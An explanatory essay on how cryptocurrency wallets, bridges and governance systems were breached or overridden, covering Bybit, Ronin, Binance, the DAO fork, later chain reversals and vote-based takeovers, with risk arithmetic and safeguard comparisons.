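A delegatecall lets another program's instructions change the wallet's own records, whereas an ordinary call sends money or an instruction to another address. One of those records held the address of the code containing the approval rule. The attackers' program had an instruction named "transfer", which moved no money but replaced that address with the address of their own code. The signers approved this change thinking it was a payment. From then on the wallet ran the attackers' code, and the three-signature rule no longer applied.

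The attackers emptied the wallet in under 15 minutes. Someone removed the malicious code from Safe's website two minutes after the attack, as Sikder (2025) reports in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*.

Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last to sign. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* summarises the account he gave in a livestream two hours after the theft. He had checked that the web address belonged to Safe, and the page showed the correct recipient and details, but he had not checked the data on his Ledger before signing.

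Checking might not have helped much. Rivas and colleagues recreated both requests and found that they looked slightly different, but the important part was a long string of characters that people cannot read. The clearest warning was the operation number, which was 1 (a delegatecall) instead of 0, but Bybit had already used a delegatecall for a genuine transfer on 14 January.

Bybit's rule stopped any one employee from moving the money alone, but it would not have stopped three signers who agreed to steal it. Customers would have had no time to react, because the contract acts as soon as Ethereum processes a valid transaction. The actual theft became visible on the public blockchain only once it was under way.

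### Five keys and one screen

Threshold approval reduces risk greatly if the keys fail independently. Suppose an attacker has probability $p$ of compromising each of $n$ keys, and needs $k$ of them. The chance of getting at least $k$ is

$$Q = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

where $\binom{n}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose $i$ keys out of $n$. For a 3-of-5 rule and a 5 per cent risk for each key, the three terms cover the compromise of exactly three, four and five keys:

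$$Q = 10(0.05)^3(0.95)^2 + 5(0.05)^4(0.95) + (0.05)^5 \approx 0.00116$$

That is about 0.12 per cent, far below the 5 per cent risk of a single key. Now suppose that all five keyholders read transactions on the same screen, and that an attacker who controls it can deceive them all. If the chance of that is $c$, and it is independent of the risk to the keys, the total risk is

$$R = c + (1-c)\,Q$$

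With a 2 per cent risk for the screen, this gives

$$R = 0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.00116 \approx 0.0211$$

or about 2.1 per cent, 18 times the earlier figure. Nearly all of it comes from the screen, so requiring more signatures hardly helps.

Requiring more signatures also makes the owners more likely to be unable to use their own money. A k-of-n rule blocks them when more than $n-k$ keyholders are unavailable. The last column below assumes that each keyholder is unavailable 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others.

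| Rule | Theft through the keys alone | Theft through the keys or the screen | Too few keyholders available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 0.05% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 2.0% | 8.1% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 2.0% | 41% |

Requiring all five signers instead of any three reduces the total theft risk by about a twentieth and leaves the wallet unusable two days in five. Absences can also have a common cause, such as the pandemic, which kept the root key's officers at home.

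The percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real value of $c$ for a website like Safe's. But there had been some warning. Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident* says Check Point had reported attackers misusing the same Safe function the previous July.

### Nine keys at Ronin

Approvals can also fail together for reasons other than a shared screen. Ronin, a blockchain built for the online game Axie Infinity, had a bridge that held players' money on Ethereum and paid it out when five of nine validators signed a withdrawal. If each key had carried an independent 5 per cent risk of being compromised, the chance of losing at least five would have been about one in 30,000.

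Sky Mavis, the game's maker, ran four of the nine validators, according to its own report on the theft. A fifth belonged to the Axie DAO, a separate organisation connected with the game. In November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with heavy traffic, the DAO allowed it to sign on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. When attackers broke into Sky Mavis in March 2022, they gained its four keys and used the old permission to obtain the fifth signature. Ronin lost more than $600 million, according to HKU's *Hackers drained US$1.4 billion of cryptocurrency from Bybit exchange* (2025).

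In effect, the 5-of-9 rule had become a 1-of-1 rule, because one company, Sky Mavis, could produce enough signatures. With a 5 per cent chance of a break-in at Sky Mavis, the risk would have been at least 5 per cent, about 1,500 times the figure for independently held keys. Sky Mavis could also have taken the money itself. The Bybit attackers had to deceive each signer, while the Ronin attackers needed nobody's consent.

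Sky Mavis then raised the threshold to eight of nine, which would have required signatures from at least three validators outside its reach. But the higher threshold also lets any two validators halt withdrawals by going offline.

### Binance: signatures without approvers

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. By early November, Binance and other companies had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of it. The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, the North Korean group that Safe blamed for the attack on Bybit. North Korea denied involvement.

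According to Binance's report, as described in Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026), the attack began in June, when an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered programming tool. Binance replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned whom he worked with. In September they offered another engineer a fake job and had him download a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used his computer and an internal AI tool to reach the machines of two wallet developers. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) adds that one machine held a token for installing software on Binance's servers, and that the theft bypassed the usual withdrawal process.

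The attackers then ran a script that made Binance's signing service approve their payments. In the first four minutes, five hot wallets sent out 233.46 million XRP, another cryptocurrency.

The Binance theft did not depend on deceiving a human approver, because none was involved. Hot wallets have to pay customers at any hour, and *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) explains that they do so without a person approving each payment. Binance did divide control of its keys among machines, according to *Binance Details $6.34B Hot Wallet Exploit Path* (Basis Desk, 2026), an AI-written summary of news coverage. It used multi-party computation, which lets several computers produce a signature together without any of them holding the whole key, so a thief who steals one computer's share gains nothing. But if all the computers act on requests from one signing service, whoever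 controls that service can get a valid signature without anyone consenting to the payment.

The largest single loss, like the one at Bybit, came from a change of rule. Since May 2025, an ordinary Ethereum wallet has been able to sign an authorization that puts a program in control of it. The authorization must include the number of the wallet's next transaction. Binance's main Ethereum wallet sent transactions so often that the attackers could not predict this number, so they had the service sign fifty authorizations with consecutive numbers. One matched, and less than four minutes later a single transaction removed about $2.53 billion.

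Divided control then slowed the defenders. Greig (2026) reports in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* that Binance said it lost time because it had to invent procedures for revoking access during the attack. Basis Desk attributes the difficulty to the multi-party system, in which no single key could cancel the note. The last unauthorised transfer left almost four hours after the first.

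### A second screen, and people who do not read it

The most direct remedy for Bybit's problem is to show each signer the transaction on a device that the website cannot alter. Some hardware wallets already display a message's separate fields, but Rivas and colleagues point out that the standard these wallets use cannot translate an instruction nested inside another one, which is where the attackers put theirs. They suggest a simpler contract that can only make ordinary transfers, with messages short enough to read and no delegatecall for an attacker to use.

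A readable screen would not have helped at Ronin, where the attackers already controlled the signatures, or at Binance, where nobody was looking. It may not help people who approve by habit either. Someone who has signed hundreds of harmless transfers expects the next one to be harmless, and may assume that the other signers have checked it. Rivas and colleagues consider signing without reading "highly likely to occur" and want designers to plan for it.

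The measurements of how often people ignore warnings come from other settings. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of alerts. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt found that users clicked through 70 per cent of Chrome's warnings about faulty certificates, but only 33 per cent of Firefox's. The gap suggests that design matters, though the two browsers' users may also have differed. Many such alerts are false alarms, so ignoring them is often reasonable. A person moving a fortune has more reason to look than a person opening a web page, but Zhou still skipped the check on one of the largest wallets in the industry.

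Habit also undermines the arithmetic of checking. Suppose each of three signers independently has a 50 per cent chance of spotting a false transaction and stopping it. An attacker who controls the screen then succeeds only if all three miss it, which cuts the 2 per cent risk to

$$0.02 \times (1-0.5)^3 = 0.0025$$

or 0.25 per cent. If all three skip the check because each relies on the others, the risk stays at 2 per cent.

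### Checks that do not depend on attention

A separate checking tool avoids the problem of habit because it runs the same check every time. In Bybit's case the check would have been simple, because the attackers' code attached each signature to the original transfer, which was not what the signer had signed. Safe's server apparently accepted the mismatch, but since the theft Safe has made it reject such proposals. Bybit could also have run its own program, on a separate computer, to compare every signature with the intended transfer. The program would have had to raise the alarm before the third signature, because after that the attackers could send the transaction to Ethereum themselves, as they did.

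At Ronin, an independent program could have looked for withdrawals with no matching record on the game's blockchain. At Binance, a similar program could have refused to sign any payment that did not match a customer's request. But the Binance attackers could install software on the company's servers, so they might have altered the program too if they could reach it.

Limits on amounts work only if they also cover changes to the rules. A cap on each transaction would not have stopped the Bybit message, because its amount was zero, and the attackers' code would then have replaced any cap written into the wallet's old code. Binance's fifty notes contained no payment, so a cap would not have stopped them either, although it could have slowed the ordinary transfers that came before them. Keeping less money in each wallet is cruder but harder to get around. Zhou said that Bybit's other wallets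 were unaffected.

A time delay would have suited Bybit's cold wallet, which did not need to make payments within minutes. If changes to the wallet's code had taken effect only after a day, Bybit could have noticed the pending change and moved the money out under the old rule. Binance could not hold every customer's withdrawal for a day, but it could have delayed signing notes that hand over control of a wallet, since customers do not wait for those. At Ronin, even a delay of several days would have run out before anyone looked, because Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days later, when a user tried to withdraw 5,000 ether and could not.

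## The DAO fork and later reversals by a blockchain's operators

The Bybit thieves changed the rules of one wallet by deceiving its owners. The people who run a blockchain can change the rules for every wallet on it if enough of them agree, and some have used this power to take back stolen money.

A blockchain is a list of transactions, and many computers store identical copies of it. New transactions arrive in blocks, and each block contains the hash of the one before, as in the hash chains described earlier. The software on every computer checks each new block and rejects any that breaks the rules, for example by moving money out of an account without a signature from the account's key. In 2016, Ethereum's miners competed with computing power for the right to add blocks. Ethereum and many newer blockchains now use validators instead. Validators deposit some of the blockchain's currency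 as a stake, and their influence depends on the size of that stake.

A miner who edits the software to award themselves a million coins gains nothing, because everyone else's computers reject the block. But the rules have no force beyond the software that enforces them, and each operator chooses which software to install. Suppose ten miners with equal computing power run a blockchain, and seven of them want to act against a thief. They can do so in two ways:

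- **A soft fork adds a restriction.** The seven install software that refuses the thief's transactions. If one of the other three includes such a transaction in a block, the seven ignore that block and build on the one before it. Their chain soon has more computing work behind it, and the other three miners' software switches to it automatically. The freeze therefore works without their consent.
- **A hard fork permits something the old software forbids.** The seven install software that takes the money back without the thief's signature. The other three miners' software rejects that block, however long the new chain grows. Two blockchains now share the same past, and everyone can choose between them.

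### The flaw in The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that held its money in a program on Ethereum and let its members vote on how to spend it. Members who wanted to leave could use a function called "split", which moved their share into a new fund called a child DAO. The program paid out a member's share before reducing the member's balance to zero. An attacker with a share of 100 ether could write a program that called "split" again during the payment. The balance would still be 100, so The DAO would pay another 100, and the attacker's program could keep repeating the call.

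On 17 June 2016 an attacker began exploiting a flaw in The DAO, and took 3.6 million ether, worth about $50 million, according to DL News' *Gnosis Chain forks to recover $9m lost in Balancer hack*. Ethereum's co-founder, Vitalik Buterin, pointed out the same day in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016) that the attacker could not yet spend it, because the rules for child DAOs imposed a wait of about 27 days. A group of friendly hackers then used the same flaw to move The DAO's remaining ether, originally worth around $100 million, into a fund of their own, according to the computer security blog Hacking Distributed (2016).

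### Why the freeze failed

Buterin's post proposed a soft fork in which miners would reject any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its child funds, while past transactions would stand. A week later the developers of Geth, a widely used program for running Ethereum, released a version with this option. Szilágyi (2016), in *DAO Wars*, described how miners would vote. Each block has a limit on computation, which miners can raise or lower. Supporters' software would lower it from 4.7 million units, and the freeze would begin if it had reached 4 million or less by block 1,800,000. Miners who did not update counted as opponents. Users whose computers only checked blocks had no vote.

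Two days before the freeze was due to start, the Cornell computer scientist Emin Gün Sirer and two students found a flaw that led the developers to abandon it. Miners could not tell whether a transaction would touch The DAO without running it, so an attacker could flood them with transactions that performed long calculations and touched The DAO only at the end. Miners would run the calculations, discard the results and collect no fee.

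Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016) argued that anyone could punish a majority of miners in this way for trying to censor transactions based on what the transactions did. Buterin welcomed this, telling IBTimes that it stopped a few large miners from censoring others. But it doesn't prevent miners from blocking particular accounts, because a computer can check who sent a transaction before running it. Validators on other blockchains have since frozen money by blocking accounts.

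### The fork of 20 July

Ethereum's operators now had to choose between a hard fork and letting the attacker keep the money. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, insisted that the decision did not belong to the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit behind much of Ethereum's development. But Geth's developers had to choose a default setting, and they let an online poll called carbonvote decide it. The poll weighted votes by the amount of ether each voter held. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* put support at 87 per cent of the ether whose owners voted.

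On 20 July, at block 1,920,000, the new software moved about 12 million ether into a recovery contract. This was more than three times what the attacker had taken, because it included the friendly hackers' fund. The DAO's investors could withdraw one ether for every 100 of their tokens. The fork changed balances without the account holders' signatures, though it erased no past transactions. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, called the transfer "an irregular state change" and reported that roughly 85 per cent of miners had joined the new chain. On the same day, Bitcoin Magazine's *Rejecting Today's Hard Fork, the Ethereum Classic Project Continues* put the new chain's share of computing power well above 90 per cent.

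A minority kept the old chain running and named it Ethereum Classic. Everyone who owned ether before the fork now had the same amount on each chain, as Buterin (2016) noted in *Onward from the Hard Fork*. A payment signed for one chain was also valid on the other. If Ana paid Ben 10 ether on the new chain, Ben could copy her signed transaction to the old one and collect 10 there too. The Foundation recommended a program that separated the two holdings, but put its own money and staff behind the new chain. Anyone who wanted Geth to follow the old chain had to change a setting.

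### "Code is law" and the reply

Ethereum's website had promised applications that ran exactly as programmed, without third-party interference. In its declaration of independence, Ethereum Classic (2016) accused the Foundation's leaders of breaking that promise. It conceded that rescuing The DAO had "felt right" at first, but objected that if a majority could cancel one transaction on moral grounds, it could cancel any. It also objected that the attacker's ether had become worth less than everyone else's, although all units of a currency should have equal value.

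The minority's slogan was "code is law". In *Code is Law and the Quest for Justice*, a post on Ethereum Classic's blog, Arvicco (2016) compared the slogan to the law of gravity and rejected some people's interpretation that whatever a program allows is legal. Gravity ensures that a piano pushed out of a window will fall, but it is no defence in court if the piano kills someone. Similarly, Arvicco argued, transactions on the blockchain should be final, and victims of theft should go to the courts. A blockchain community has no body of law, judges or appeals, and if it helps one set of victims "just this one time", it has to explain why it refuses the next.

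Supporters of the fork replied that the users' consent was the real rule, and the software only recorded what they had agreed. Gün Sirer told IBTimes (*Soft fork vulnerability means a mining oligopoly cannot engage in censorship*) that the community had demanded the fork, so it would not centralise Ethereum. Buterin considered hard forks more democratic than soft forks because everyone had to take part, not just a few miners. Both thought a young system could correct one large mistake without setting much of a precedent.

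Consent to the fork was not entirely clear, because votes in the poll were weighted by wealth and the winning option became the default setting. Fortune (2016) reported that opponents also complained that some influential people lobbying for the fork had invested in The DAO and stood to get their own money back. However, the courts could do little for victims unless somebody could identify the attacker.

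Alex Van de Sande, a designer at the Foundation, had hoped to avoid the fork and had wanted such a reversal to be technically impossible. He concluded from the debate that it would always be possible, whether or not Ethereum went ahead. The same is true of Ethereum Classic. Its principles allow upgrades and forbid any change to past transactions, but its software cannot stop operators from installing a version that makes such a change. The rule therefore lasts only as long as operators refuse to install one.

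Ethereum has not reversed another theft since the DAO fork. Its community quickly dismissed talk of reversing the Bybit theft, which was about 30 times larger in dollars than the DAO's (Noda 2026, *Flow's $3.9M Exploit and the Rollback That Almost Was*). Operators of other blockchains, however, tried to reverse three thefts in 2025.

### Sui: a freeze, then a vote

In May 2025 thieves took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Validators froze $162 million of it by refusing transactions from two of the thieves' accounts, and held a vote only afterward.

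Validators voted on an upgrade to return the frozen money without the thieves' signatures. According to the Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025), their votes counted in proportion to their stake. The proposal needed more than half of the stake to take part and more "yes" than "no" votes. The Foundation kept its own stake out of the vote to stay neutral, though it was also lending Cetus money for the recovery. Ordinary holders could not vote directly but could move their stake to a validator they agreed with. Voting opened on 27 May and could have lasted a week, but it ended after two days, with 90.9 per cent of the stake in favour. Fewer than 1 per cent of validators voted against, according to The Defiant, a news site.

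The upgrade only let a chosen account act as each thief's account for one transaction, which the developers specified in advance. The money went to a wallet that needed four of six signatures. Cetus, the Sui Foundation and the security company OtterSec held two keys each, so any two of them could release the money. OtterSec was supposed to check every payment against the published recovery plan, but Cetus and the Foundation could have paid out the money without OtterSec.

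Sui's design gives a minority little chance of continuing an old chain. Validators holding more than two thirds of the stake must accept a transaction before it is confirmed, so opponents with a few per cent cannot confirm anything unless they first rewrite the rules. The same threshold lets validators with one third of the stake freeze an account by refusing its transactions.

### Flow: the rollback that outsiders stopped

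On 27 December 2025, an attacker counterfeited tokens on Flow, a blockchain built for consumer applications, and withdrew about $3.9 million. According to Flow (2026), validators halted the network within six hours of the first malicious transaction.

Flow's developers then proposed restoring the network to its state before the attack. This was more drastic than the DAO fork because it would have erased about six hours of everyone's transactions. The main objection came from companies that run bridges, which move money between blockchains. If a customer had sent $1,000 out of Flow during those hours, the bridge would have taken the money on Flow and paid out the same amount on another blockchain. A rollback would have returned the $1,000 to the customer's Flow account, but the bridge could not have recovered what it paid out. The rollback would not have recovered the stolen money either,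 because the attacker had already moved it to other blockchains.

Alex Smirnov, co-founder of the bridge company deBridge, said nobody had consulted him. He warned that the rollback would probably do far more financial damage than the attack, as The Defiant's *Flow Back Online After Token Drops 40% on $4M Exploit* reports. Two days after the attack, Flow dropped the rollback and kept every transaction made before the halt. It restricted 1,060 accounts instead, and on 30 January 2026 a governance council destroyed 87.4 billion counterfeit tokens. Noda describes the bridge companies' opposition as a veto. They had no formal vote, but Flow needed their cooperation to stay connected to other blockchains.

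### Gnosis Chain: penalties for staying behind

In November 2025 thieves stole $128 million from Balancer, an exchange that operates on several blockchains. Validators on one of these, Gnosis Chain, froze $9.4 million through a soft fork. Returning the money to its owners required a hard fork, which Philippe Schommers, Gnosis's head of infrastructure, announced on 12 December. The hard fork took effect ten days later, after a majority of validators had installed the new software.

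Schommers warned that operators who did not follow the majority "will get penalized", according to The Defiant's *Gnosis Hard Fork to Recover Balancer Funds Sparks Debate on Immutability*. The day after the fork, Gnosis repeated the warning to those who had not upgraded. Barbosa (2025) explains that they could lose their staking rewards and, in extreme cases, part of their deposits. Blockchains like this one routinely penalise absent validators, and the software treats a validator on another chain as absent. Even so, this made dissent expensive. A miner who disliked the DAO fork in 2016 could point the same machines at the old chain, but a dissenting Gnosis validator's deposit would shrink because it was on the majority's chain.

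Schommers argued that the fork preserved the chain's immutability because it did not change the chain's history. Critics worried more about future cases. One user complained of unequal treatment, since earlier thefts had not led to a fork. Ignas, a pseudonymous commentator, asked whether the chain would now fork for every theft or only for those above some share of deposits, and whether programmers would become careless if they expected a rescue. Lefteris Karapetsas, a software developer, defended the fork, arguing that "choosing not to act is not neutrality." Gnosis promised to draft a framework for future cases. Schommers hoped that validators would eventually lose the power to censor transactions.

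| Blockchain | Who decided | How long it took | What opponents could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum, 2016 | Miners and users, by choosing software after a poll | 33 days from theft to fork | Keep the old chain and own coins on both |
| Sui, 2025 | Validators, first by freezing accounts and then by a vote | Two days of voting, a week after the theft | Move their stake to a validator who voted no, or sell |
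| Flow, 2025 | Developers proposed a rollback; validators and a council carried out a narrower plan | Under six hours to halt; 34 days to destroy the tokens | Withhold cooperation, as the bridge companies threatened to |
| Gnosis Chain, 2025 | Validators, by choosing software | Seven weeks from theft to fork | Refuse the update and face penalties |

No insider could have made any of these changes alone. Nobody could have hidden them either, because outsiders can read both the blockchain and the new software. But a blockchain can't enforce its rules if nearly all its operators agree to break them. Users' main protection is then the ability to leave, and opponents could leave on better terms in 2016 than in 2025.

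Validators on Sui and Gnosis Chain froze the money before the votes on recovering it, so voting against recovery would have left it locked up, of no use to the thieves or the victims. The 90.9 per cent support for returning it is therefore weaker evidence that users approved of the freeze.

### What 705 thefts and failures show

Blockchain operators disagree about how broad an override should be and who should hold it. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, sort emergency powers on a grid with these two dimensions. The first is scope:

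| Scope | What the override affects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Network | The whole blockchain | The DAO fork |
| Asset | One currency or token | Gnosis's bridge board halting withdrawals of major tokens |
| Protocol | One application | Balancer pausing some of its pools |
| Module | One feature of an application | A lending service suspending forced sales |
| Account | Named accounts | The freeze on Sui |

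The second dimension is authority, which may lie with a fixed set of keyholders, a delegated body such as a standing emergency council, or a broad vote. (A vote protects users only as long as nobody can buy or borrow a majority.) Elem and Talmon propose weighing the options with the formula

$$\text{Cost}(m) = C(m) + \sum_{h} \Pr[h]\,\bigl(T(m)\,D(h) + B(m)\bigr)$$

where $m$ is the emergency power, $C$ the cost in lost trust of having it at all, $\Pr[h]$ the probability of attack $h$, $T$ the time needed to stop it, $D$ the loss per minute and $B$ the one-off disruption to everyone else.

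Suppose an attack would cost $100,000 a minute and an intervention would cause $1 million of disruption. Keyholders would stop the attack in 30 minutes, but their power costs $2 million in lost trust whether or not an attack occurs. A council would take 90 minutes and cost $1 million in lost trust. If the chance of an attack is 10 per cent, the expected cost is 2 + 0.1 × (3 + 1) = $2.4 million with keyholders and 1 + 0.1 × (9 + 1) = $2 million with a council. At 30 per cent, the figures are $3.2 million and $4 million, so the keyholders become cheaper. These numbers are invented, and Elem and Talmon admit that nobody can estimate the costs of lost trust and disruption with much confidence.

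The data cover 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. An emergency power could have helped in 601 of them and was used in 130, and the researchers could verify the details for 52. Keyholders typically contained an attack in about 30 minutes, while delegated bodies took 60 to 90 minutes and votes took days or weeks.

Narrow interventions, aimed at an account or a module, did no worse than those aimed at a whole application or network. They prevented an average of 43.5 per cent of the loss, compared with 40.4 per cent for broad ones, and took a median of 90 minutes to contain an attack, compared with 114. This suggests that operators can often spare uninvolved users without losing effectiveness, but the evidence is thin. A gap of three percentage points among 52 hand-picked cases could easily be due to chance. Operators may also choose broad measures for the attacks that are hardest to stop. Elem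 and Talmon also assumed that broader interventions cause more harm to bystanders, and did not measure that harm.

Votes appear to have the highest success rate, at 87.8 per cent, but that figure comes from five cases, including the DAO, Sui and Gnosis Chain. On Sui and Gnosis Chain, a faster freeze had already secured the money.

Narrow measures can also fail. After the Balancer theft, the operators of another blockchain, Sonic, froze the suspected thief's accounts within two hours. The freeze blocked direct transfers, but the thief signed permissions that let a different account move the money, and 78.5 per cent of it was lost.

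The Balancer theft also showed the risk of giving up an override. Balancer had built some of its pools so that its power to pause them expired after a fixed period. The team limited the loss by pausing the pools still within that period, but nobody could stop the attack on the others. StakeWise, a service for people who stake their currency, recovered $20.7 million from the same thief by destroying tokens in the thief's wallet and issuing replacements. Its team then started a vote on whether to give up the power to do this.

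### Freezing functions in 16 of 166 networks

Elem and Talmon cite a Bybit scan of 166 blockchain networks, which found active freezing functions in the software of 16 and concluded that another 19 could add them with fairly small changes. Together these make up about 21 per cent of the networks.

The operators of VeChain, one of the networks on Bybit's list, objected to the description. They said that their validators enforce a list of blocked accounts authorised by a community vote after a theft in 2019, and that no administrator can freeze an account alone. Both descriptions can be true, because Bybit was counting what the software could do and VeChain was explaining who could authorise it.

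The count also doesn't reliably show which networks could reverse a theft. Ethereum had no freezing function in 2016, but its operators moved 12 million ether by installing new software.

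## Takeovers by vote: Steem, Beanstalk and Tornado Cash

Ethereum's operators reversed the DAO theft by each choosing to run new software. Many other blockchains, and most of the large applications that run on them, let the owners of a particular token vote on changes. One token usually carries one vote, because a blockchain records accounts rather than people, and one person can open thousands of accounts. But anyone can buy votes by buying tokens. At Steem, Beanstalk and Tornado Cash, the software counted votes as written, and the wrong people still gained control of the rules.

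Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) describe the usual procedure in *SoK*. A holder with enough tokens submits a proposal, typically a program that will make the change. After a delay, the software records how many votes each account has, and voting runs for several days. The proposal passes if it wins a majority and turnout reaches a minimum, the quorum. The program often runs only after a further delay. Organisations governed this way call themselves decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs.

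### Steem: a promise the software did not enforce

Steem is a blockchain built for Steemit, a social media site that pays its users in a token called STEEM. Token holders elect the blockchain's 20 main operators, known as witnesses. Each account could vote for up to 30 witnesses, with all its tokens counting in full toward each one, so the bloc with the most tokens could fill all 20 places. If one bloc had 45 million tokens and another had 40 million, each of the first bloc's 20 candidates would beat all of the second's.

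The company behind the site had collected a large stake in Steem's earliest days. By agreement with the community, it had never used this stake to vote for witnesses, according to Brave New Coin. The Block's *Tron takeover?* reports that on 14 February 2020 the chairman announced he had sold the company to Justin Sun, founder of the blockchain Tron. Sun put the stake at 65 million STEEM. The witnesses feared he would vote with it, and later that month they froze it with a soft fork.

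On 2 March, Steemit and Tron replaced the witnesses with 20 of their own and lifted the freeze. They won the vote with help from the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, which voted with STEEM their customers had deposited. The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020) reports that Binance and Huobi denied taking bribes and withdrew their votes. It also reports that several Steemit employees, including the lead blockchain developer, resigned. Sun defended himself by accusing the witnesses of violating the "sanctity of private property", according to CoinDesk's *Steem Community Mobilizes Popular Vote in Battle With Justin Sun*.

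Both sides had overridden rules. The witnesses froze tokens because of a promise the previous owner had made, although the new owner had broken no rule in the software. That promise was no more binding than the word of Schelling's house buyer before he made his bet. Sun's side broke the promise and used depositors' votes to take control without consulting them.

On 20 March, Sun's opponents launched Hive, a copy of Steem that kept its history and most balances but left out the disputed stake. Users who moved there escaped Sun's control, though Hive's founders had to override his property rights again. Hive later required tokens to be staked for 30 days before they could count in witness elections.

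### Beanstalk: a majority that lasted one transaction

Beanstalk issued a currency called the Bean, meant to stay worth one dollar, and gave votes to people who deposited money with it. Ordinary proposals took effect only after voting had closed, but an emergency function let a proposal take effect immediately if it was at least 24 hours old and had two thirds of the votes. Stephens explains in *Flash loan governance vulnerability*, an analysis from the security company Veridise, that this function counted whatever deposits Beanstalk held at that moment, so money deposited seconds earlier counted as much as money deposited months before.

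The attack in April 2022 went as follows:

1. On 16 April the attacker spent about 70 ether on Beans and deposited them, which was enough to qualify to make proposals.
2. The attacker submitted two proposals. One would donate $250,000 to Ukraine. The other referred to an address that did not yet contain any code, so nobody could read what it would do.
3. A day later, the attacker took out flash loans of more than $1 billion. A flash loan lasts for a single transaction, and the blockchain cancels the whole transaction if the borrower fails to repay. The lender therefore asks for no security.
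4. The attacker deposited the borrowed money, received about 79 per cent of the votes and used the emergency function.
5. The second proposal's code sent the depositors' assets to the attacker, who repaid the loans and kept the rest.

Everything from the loan to the repayment took place in one transaction, so nobody could react in between.

The developers' own statement, *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (Beanstalk Farms, 2022), puts the theft at about $77 million in assets other than Beans. Other accounts give a total loss of about $182 million. gmhacker.eth's *Hack Analysis* attributes the difference to Beans that the team later destroyed, while Stephens attributes it to loan repayments, fees and trading losses.

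Before the attack, a user had warned Beanstalk about vote manipulation. According to *Beanstalk dismissed governance attacks lost 182 million*, an administrator replied that it was "not a concern in any capacity" until people could trade the voting rights. The attacker did not need to buy voting rights, because Beanstalk issued new ones for every deposit.

### Tornado Cash: code that changed after the vote

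Tornado Cash mixes its users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. Its rules were stricter than Beanstalk's. Tornado Cash's *Governance* (2023) describes a five-day vote, a quorum of 25,000 votes and a two-day wait before a proposal could take effect. Voters had to lock up their tokens for about eight days, which ruled out flash loans. The page also warned that a proposal's code might be malicious and advised voters to check that its source was public.

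In May 2023 an attacker submitted a proposal that closely resembled one the holders had already approved. It was supposed to penalise participants who cheated, according to the newsletter writer Molly White. But the holders were voting for a program at a particular address, and that program contained an instruction that let the attacker delete it. After the vote, the attacker did so and put different code at the same address. On 20 May this code gave the attacker 1.2 million votes, compared with about 700,000 genuine ones.

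The attacker took 483,000 of Tornado Cash's TORN tokens and exchanged most of them for ether worth $890,000, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023). The price of TORN halved. The original pools that held users' money were safe because their code gave token holders no power over them.

The attacker then proposed to give back control, and the holders approved this on 26 May by 517,000 votes to none. The attacker could have defeated the proposal with the 1.2 million false votes, so the holders regained control only because the attacker allowed it. Fortune (2023) suggests that the attacker had little use for the voting system after draining much of the organisation's money.

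The voting software could have prevented the swap by storing the program's hash when voting opened and refusing to run any program that didn't match it. Since March 2024, Ethereum has also stopped authors from deleting existing programs in this way.

### Which safeguards would have worked

No voting rule can bind a majority that agrees to break the rules, because the majority can change them. A single person who gathers enough tokens can be that majority. Safeguards can only make it harder to gain a majority suddenly or secretly, or give others time to respond.

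| Safeguard | Steem | Beanstalk | Tornado Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting rights fixed at an earlier date | Would have kept out the exchanges' newly staked tokens | Would have stopped the attack | No help, since genuine holders approved the proposal |
| Wait before a change takes effect | Time for users to leave | Time for depositors to withdraw | Already in place, and failed |
| Minimum turnout | No help | No help | Already in place, and failed |
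| Veto | Depends on who held it | Would have worked if the holder had seen through the disguise | Would have worked if the holder had spotted the instruction |

If voting rights are fixed at an earlier date, borrowed money is useless unless the borrower can keep it for longer than one transaction. OpenZeppelin's code, which many of these organisations reuse, counts the votes each account had when voting opened. On Steem, where elections never close, a waiting period for new tokens, like Hive's, has the same effect. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) proposes a version that also takes account of how long people have held their tokens. But the date must leave honest holders time to prepare. In many DAOs, tokens count only if their owner has already assigned their votes to a representative, and holders have no time to do that if an attacker opens voting one block after making a proposal.

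A quorum protects a system when most voters aren't paying attention. Feichtinger and colleagues describe an attacker who submitted more than 20 pointless proposals to Synthetify, an inactive trading service, over two months. Nobody else voted, so the attacker hid a theft in another proposal and passed it. A quorum larger than the attacker's holdings would have prevented this. It would not have stopped Beanstalk's attacker, who had 79 per cent of the votes, more than any reasonable quorum would require.

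The evidence for vetoes is better. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines ten attempts to capture a DAO by acquiring tokens. Five failed, each because a trusted party could cancel the proposal or refuse to carry it out. One attack, on Yuan Finance, succeeded when somebody who held a veto did not use it. At Venus, a lending service, a proposal to take over the treasury won most of the votes, but the veto holder blocked it. The veto saved the money, but its holder could also overrule the voters on anything else.

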